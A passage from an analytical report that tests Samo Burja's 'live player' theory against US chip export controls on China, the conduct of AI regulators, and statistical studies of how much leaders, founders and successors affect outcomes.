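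But Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out of China. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, Beijing was steering companies towards domestic suppliers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that it also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing can shut out Nvidia by itself, it does not need an American ban to protect Huawei. Burja could reply that the ban persuaded Beijing to shut Nvidia out. That is probably true in part, but China had set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, so the ban strengthened an existing policy.

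Defenders of the controls judge them by China's computing power, and by that measure their case is strong. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year. It puts this output at less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. Even if the true share were several times larger, Huawei could lead the Chinese market and still leave Chinese AI developers far short of chips.

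Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that US export controls should stay. His reasons mostly concern manufacturing. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Huawei lacks the machines that print the finest circuits, enough advanced packaging capacity, and unrestricted access to the fast memory that AI chips need. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98% capacity, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year.

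This is a serious problem for the subsidy argument, because a protected market raises output only if the factories can grow. It also suggests treating chips and chipmaking machines differently. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, agrees with Burja that broad chip bans hasten China's rise, but wants to keep the restrictions on machines because it considers them far more effective at slowing China.

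The evidence from AI models is less clear. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That gap is small after four years of controls, but Ahmed warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that it could widen to as much as nine months.

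One reason is a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence for data centres abroad to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such centres provide about 30% of the AI computing power those companies use. Tencent has said its next generation of models may take longer, and Alibaba has said it may scale back its data centre plans. In Burja's terms, though the application is not his, this computing power was borrowed, and Washington has now withdrawn it. An economist quoted by Kok and colleagues drew a similar lesson, that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

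Smuggling complicates all of this. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If so, Chinese labs escaped part of the shortage the ban was meant to cause, and Huawei never had the fully protected market that Burja described.

Burja was right that Chinese chipmakers would gain customers, but the export controls may still have worked, because Huawei can get richer while China has less computing power. Whether the controls were worth it depends on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come within a few years, a shortage now matters more than a stronger competitor in 2035. Burja said in 2024 that slowing China might make sense if superintelligence were five years away, but not if it were 20 or 200. His position on chips therefore depends on the same forecast as his bet about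 superintelligence.

### Are the regulators live players?

This section applies Burja's test for a live player to the bodies that regulate AI, by looking at what each has done that it had not done before. The verdicts below are this report's, not Burja's.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is working from an old script. In 1938 Congress gave it power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency had already investigated OpenAI in 2023 over possible harm to consumers, so only the subject of the inquiry is new. Still, Anthropic says the inquiry could change how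 it designs its models, so the old procedure may still be useful.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, so legislators made a real adaptation when they added them during the negotiations.

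It is less clear how far the Commission can or will use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Commission routinely asks companies questions in any industry. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the companies' internal tests outside the law. If they are right, only legislators can fix the problem, by rewriting the law.

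An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether they work. Burja's account of imitation suggests they could fail if auditors copy the visible parts of a financial audit, such as checklists and signed opinions, without knowing what would reveal a dangerous model.

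The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the November chip rule, may be the closest of these bodies to being a live player. It traditionally licenses exports of goods, but it has now extended its controls to the use of chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect three days after the bureau made it public and added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. However, part of the rule only restores earlier requirements, and Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad since 2022, which a live player would presumably have noticed sooner.

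It is also hard to say who acted. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the weeks around the rule as a time of intelligence leaks, scandal and power struggles in Washington. The new idea may have come from a few officials in the bureau or from politicians above it. A whole agency is often too loosely coordinated for Burja's label to fit.

### Predictability as a virtue

Calling a regulator dead assumes that it should be doing new things. But companies need to know in advance what is legal, and citizens should get the same answer whether or not they have connections. American courts can strike down agency decisions as "arbitrary and capricious", which is roughly how a live player's decisions look to the people they affect. Regulators could issue the November chip rule quickly partly because export controls are exempt from the public consultation that most federal rules require.

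Venkatesh Rao, a writer on organisations, goes further in *Bureaucracy is Good, Actually*. He argues that the apparent faults of bureaucracies, including their opacity and their inability to take in anything that doesn't fit the form, are almost always features. He says people who want to fix them have put speed ahead of survival without examining why. He likens this rigidity to the principle that it is better to let murderers go free than to hang an innocent person. That comparison works well for courts, where the worst mistake is to punish someone wrongly, but less well for AI, where waiting for the right form could also do irreversible harm.

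Burja does not seem to have answered this objection directly, but he concedes much of it in the manuscript, where he says that bureaucracies can be extremely useful and that they restrict innovation for good reason. He asks that somebody understand the rules well enough to change them. On that view, a regulator can safely be dead in its daily work if whoever writes its rules is live. The EU's late addition of general-purpose models to its law is a fair example, and the dispute over the research exemption will show how quickly the EU can respond again.

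The harder disagreement is over who should control an agency. Burja's model favours a single owner, whereas democracies divide control on purpose. Burja himself leaned towards the democratic view in 2024, when he said that a balance between different powerful actors usually backs the law. Moses's career shows what can happen without that balance. He drove expressways through crowded New York neighbourhoods over residents' objections, and he kept control of the city's bridges and tunnels until 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller absorbed the last public authority he ran.

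## Statistical tests of whether founders and leaders matter

Burja's historical examples and the case readings were all hand-picked, which is a weakness. Statistical studies instead take every case of a certain kind, including failures, and test whether the person in charge made a difference. Burja's firm took a step in this direction in 2025, when its newsletter, Bismarck Brief, published *Identifying Live Players Who Outperform the Stock Market*, which connects his "live player" label to investment returns.

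### Live players and the stock market

Share prices are a public measure that is hard to dispute, but a list of live players could beat the market for reasons unrelated to the theory. If an analyst draws up the list in 2025 and counts returns from 2015, it will favor companies that did well, because their success is part of why the analyst thought of them. To avoid this, the analyst has to label and date each company before the period being measured, and keep companies that later collapse on the list. American technology shares also did far better than most others in those ten years, so a list full of technology founders would have looked good whoever ran the companies. Comparing each company with another of similar size, industry and recent growth would be fairer.

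Even then, the average can mislead. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that the American stock market has produced strong returns although most individual shares have not. Morningstar explains that a few companies created a disproportionate share of the wealth, and its *Only 2.4% of companies deliver all net shareholder wealth* gives an idea of how few.

Suppose the market doubles in ten years and an investor puts $1 into each of 20 companies. Nineteen of them rise by 50% and one grows fortyfold. The investor's $20 becomes $68.50, against $40 in the market, even though 19 of the 20 companies did worse than the market. The one big winner could easily be due to luck. If 2.4% of companies are big winners, a random list of 20 has about a 38% chance of containing at least one. A convincing test would therefore also include the median return, and the average without the best one or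 two companies.

Bessembinder's finding is consistent with Burja's belief that a few organisations outperform the rest by orders of magnitude, but luck alone can produce the same pattern. In a simple model, 1,024 identical companies with equally good founders each double or halve in value every year on the toss of a coin. After ten years, if heads and tails come up in their expected proportions, 638 companies are worth no more than when they started, while the top 56 hold about two-thirds of the total value.

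Share prices also reflect what investors already expect. If everybody knows that a founder is brilliant, the shares are expensive, and buyers earn an ordinary return even if the founder stays brilliant. Beating the market would show that Bismarck's analysts had noticed something investors missed. But famous live players could fail to beat it even if the theory is right. Sales, survival and successful moves into new fields are more direct measures of what a company can do.

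### The charge of circularity

Burja doesn't require a live player to succeed, but his best sign of one is a new kind of action that works. If a company is called a live player because it succeeded, then "live players succeed" is true by definition and doesn't explain the company's success.

Researchers could avoid this problem by judging companies before the outcome is known. They could give several raters the records of 100 companies up to a certain date and ask which had departed from their own routines, whether or not the change succeeded. If the raters disagreed, the label would be too vague to test. If they agreed, the researchers could wait for an industry-wide shock and see which companies adapted.

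It would count against Burja if companies rated dead adapted as well as those rated live, if organisations that lost a founder did equally well with and without a trained successor, or if organisations that work were no more likely than mediocre ones to have had an exceptional founder. The last comparison needs a measure of the founder's skill that does not depend on how the organisation turned out, or the reasoning is circular again.

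### National leaders who die in office

Economists have studied part of this problem by looking at leaders who died suddenly in office. Voters and coup plotters tend to remove leaders in bad times, which makes it hard to tell whether a change of leader caused a change in the economy. The timing of a fatal heart attack does not depend on the economy in this way.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) collected data on 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They left out 28 assassinations, because trouble in the country might have caused both the killing and an economic slump. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident, 57 of which had enough data before and after to use. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, skipping the year of the death itself.

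The death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so they did not expect a general rise or fall, and the average change was almost exactly zero. They asked instead whether the changes in either direction were larger than usual for those countries. The variance of the changes turned out to be 31% higher than normal. Growth in these countries varied by about six percentage points from year to year, which gives the size of the effect:

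leader effect = √(0.31 × 0.06² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.015

The 5 is the number of years in each average. A leader one standard deviation above the mean, better than about five in six, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Over a decade, that makes a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise be. The true effect is larger if successors resemble their predecessors more than chance would predict, because the formula leaves out any such resemblance. When Jones and Olken moved the dates of the leaders' deaths back five or six years, to times when nobody had died, the effect disappeared.

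The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate rose to 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes with them. Jones and Olken thought these results best fit the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions do not constrain them.

These results fit Burja's idea of owned power, but their most dramatic examples are awkward for his view of founders. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party state, and has grown by 2.4% a year since. Both men built new states whose economies did much better after they died. Burja could reply that Deng Xiaoping was a live player who founded the Chinese economy anew, and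 he may be right. But the deaths show only that it matters who rules an autocracy, and they are not evidence that the people who matter are mainly skilled founders.

### Telling good leaders from lucky ones

It is much easier to show that leaders differ than to show which of them are good. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few of these contributions were statistically significant.

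Jones and Olken's figures suggest why. If growth varies by six percentage points from year to year, a leader's average over eight years is still uncertain by 6 ÷ √8, or about 2.1 points. That is more than the 1.5 points by which leaders typically differ. Only about a third of the variation in leaders' records would then come from the leaders, so a president whose country grew three points faster than expected probably deserves credit for about one of those points.

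*Leadership or Luck?* (2021), by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, addresses the same problem in politics, business and sport. Their method repeatedly shuffles the order of each organisation's leaders at random and checks whether the real order explains the results better than the shuffled ones do. This comparison is necessary because leaders will seem to explain some of the variation in results even if they have no effect. If five leaders serve over 20 years in which results vary purely by chance, differences between them will on average appear to explain 4/19 of the variation, or 21%. An analyst who calls a chief executive a live player because of a few good years also risks mistaking chance for the leader's effect.

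### When founders die

Studies of companies can draw on far more deaths than studies of countries can. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide (2022) compared the firms of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died with firms whose founders had lived. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used tax records for 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of the firm at the start. The main effect of a death was reduced survival among small start-ups and slower growth among larger ones, whose sales were about 60% lower.

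To test whether losing any chief executive would do this much damage, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who hadn't. The founders' deaths did considerably more harm. Founders who had only invested money mattered less than those who worked in the firm.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version of the 2022 article, covered 205 majority owners who had died. Becker and Hvide expected a dip followed by a recovery, but the firms showed no sign of recovering four or five years later. They found no effect in the largest fifth of firms, a group that included firms with only about nine employees. The 2022 article, which covered many more deaths, did find large effects in bigger start-ups, but a typical Norwegian start-up is still very different from a company like OpenAI.

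Losing an early employee who is not a founder also hurts a start-up. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, compared about 25,000 American start-ups that had lost a member of their first-year team with closely matched ones that had not. In most firms, they counted the three best-paid people present from the start as founders and everyone else who arrived in the first year as an early joiner. An early joiner's death cut employment and revenue by about 6%, and the firm had still not recovered ten years later. When someone hired in the second year died, the firm recovered within two or three years. Losing a founder was worse, above all for the firm's survival, but losing an early joiner reduced employment by almost as much.

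Choi and colleagues explain this by "organization capital", the norms, routines and unwritten knowledge that make a firm distinctive and stay in the heads of the people who developed them. This concept is very close to Burja's tradition of knowledge, and the finding is good evidence that such knowledge exists and that firms cannot simply hire a replacement for it. But the finding also implies that more people deserve credit than Burja's theory recognizes. He allows that a tightly coordinated group can be a live player, but his theory is about founders, and many early joiners were presumably quite junior.

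In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied chief executives' hospital stays at Danish small and medium-sized firms, nearly 13,000 of them according to INSEAD (2020). These absences significantly affected profitability and investment, while absences of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effects were larger in growing firms and in industries that rely on skilled people. Becker and Hvide cite an earlier version of the paper, in which a stay of more than 30 days reduced return on assets by about one percentage point. That is small compared with the 60% fall in sales after a death, but a month in hospital is also a much smaller loss.

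### Heirs and hired managers

The succession problem has better statistical support than any other part of Burja's theory. A family firm that appoints the owner's child takes the same risk as a hereditary monarchy. Simply comparing such firms with those that hire an outsider would be misleading, because families may be keener to keep control of firms that are doing well. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, avoided this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Families whose first child was a boy were more likely to keep the job in the family, and a baby's sex has no other obvious connection with a firm's profits decades later.

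On this estimate, family succession lowered operating profitability on assets by at least four percentage points. The drop was largest in fast-growing industries, industries with highly skilled workers, and relatively large firms. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* draws on interviews at more than 2,700 firms in emerging economies and also finds that firms are worse managed after the CEO's job passes to a relative.

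Burja's account of succession would lead one to expect this, but not that professional managers from outside the family would do better. Those managers held borrowed power and had not necessarily learned anything from the founder.

### Founders who stay too long

Advisers to charities and start-ups speak of "founder's syndrome" when an organisation suffers because its founder will not give up control. Some investors seem to believe in it. In a 1985 study that Becker and Hvide cite, Johnson and colleagues examined deaths of senior managers at 53 listed American companies. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Part of the rise may have come from hopes of a takeover that the founder had been blocking, rather than from a belief that the founder had managed the company badly.

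Start-ups that replace their founders tend to do worse than those that don't, but this may only be because investors replace founders when a company is already struggling. To isolate the effect of replacement, *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) uses changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop executives from leaving for a rival. These changes altered how many outside executives a start-up could hire, for reasons unrelated to its performance. Measured this way, replacing the founder improved performance.

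This finding is compatible with the Norwegian evidence on founders' deaths. Founders die at random, including those the company badly needs, and their deaths leave no time to look for a successor, whereas investors choose whom to replace and when. The estimate also comes from start-ups where the supply of executives determined whether investors replaced the founder, so it is weak evidence about founders whom investors would have kept regardless of that supply. But the finding is a problem for anyone who thinks founders should own their power outright, because owned power prevents investors from replacing them.

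Studies of scientists offer evidence on both sides. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2010 that after 112 eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a larger study by Azoulay and two co-authors, found that after a star scientist died, people who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field, and that this new work was unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leadership while the star was alive. A leading scientist can apparently hold a tradition of knowledge together while also keeping out people who would improve it.

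### From years to generations

Most of these studies follow their subjects for between five and fifteen years, but Burja's claim is about designs that last for generations. They also measure something slightly different from founding. Becker and Hvide imagine a small restaurant whose founder chooses the street corner, the menu and the staff. After that, someone else may be able to run it equally well. If the founder then dies and nothing changes, a study of deaths will count the founder as unimportant, even though the founder made all the decisions the restaurant depends on.

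By the same logic, a founder who completely solved the succession problem would leave no dip in sales, and would look just like one who had never mattered. A 60% fall in sales shows that the firm needed its founder and, in Burja's terms, that the founder had not yet built an institution that could work without one. A study by Steven Kaplan and colleagues, which Becker and Hvide cite, comes a little closer to Burja's claim. It followed 156 fast-growing companies that later went public. Almost none changed their line of business, though their managers changed often. That early choice of business outlasted the people, but it is much simpler than the design of an institution.

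A proper test would compare how institutions were designed, rather than what happened after leaders died. Researchers could take every university or religious order founded in a given century, including those that closed, and record who designed it and whether the founder trained a successor and put that person in charge. They could then count how many were still doing their job after 50 and 100 years. Burja would predict that institutions whose founders did both lasted much longer, and that copies of existing institutions did worse than the originals.

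The prediction about copies is easier to check within a lifetime, and central banks seem hard to reconcile with it. New Zealand introduced a public inflation target in 1990, and dozens of countries have since copied the arrangement. Inflation fell in most of them, but it also fell in many countries that never adopted a target, so it is still unclear how much the arrangement contributed.
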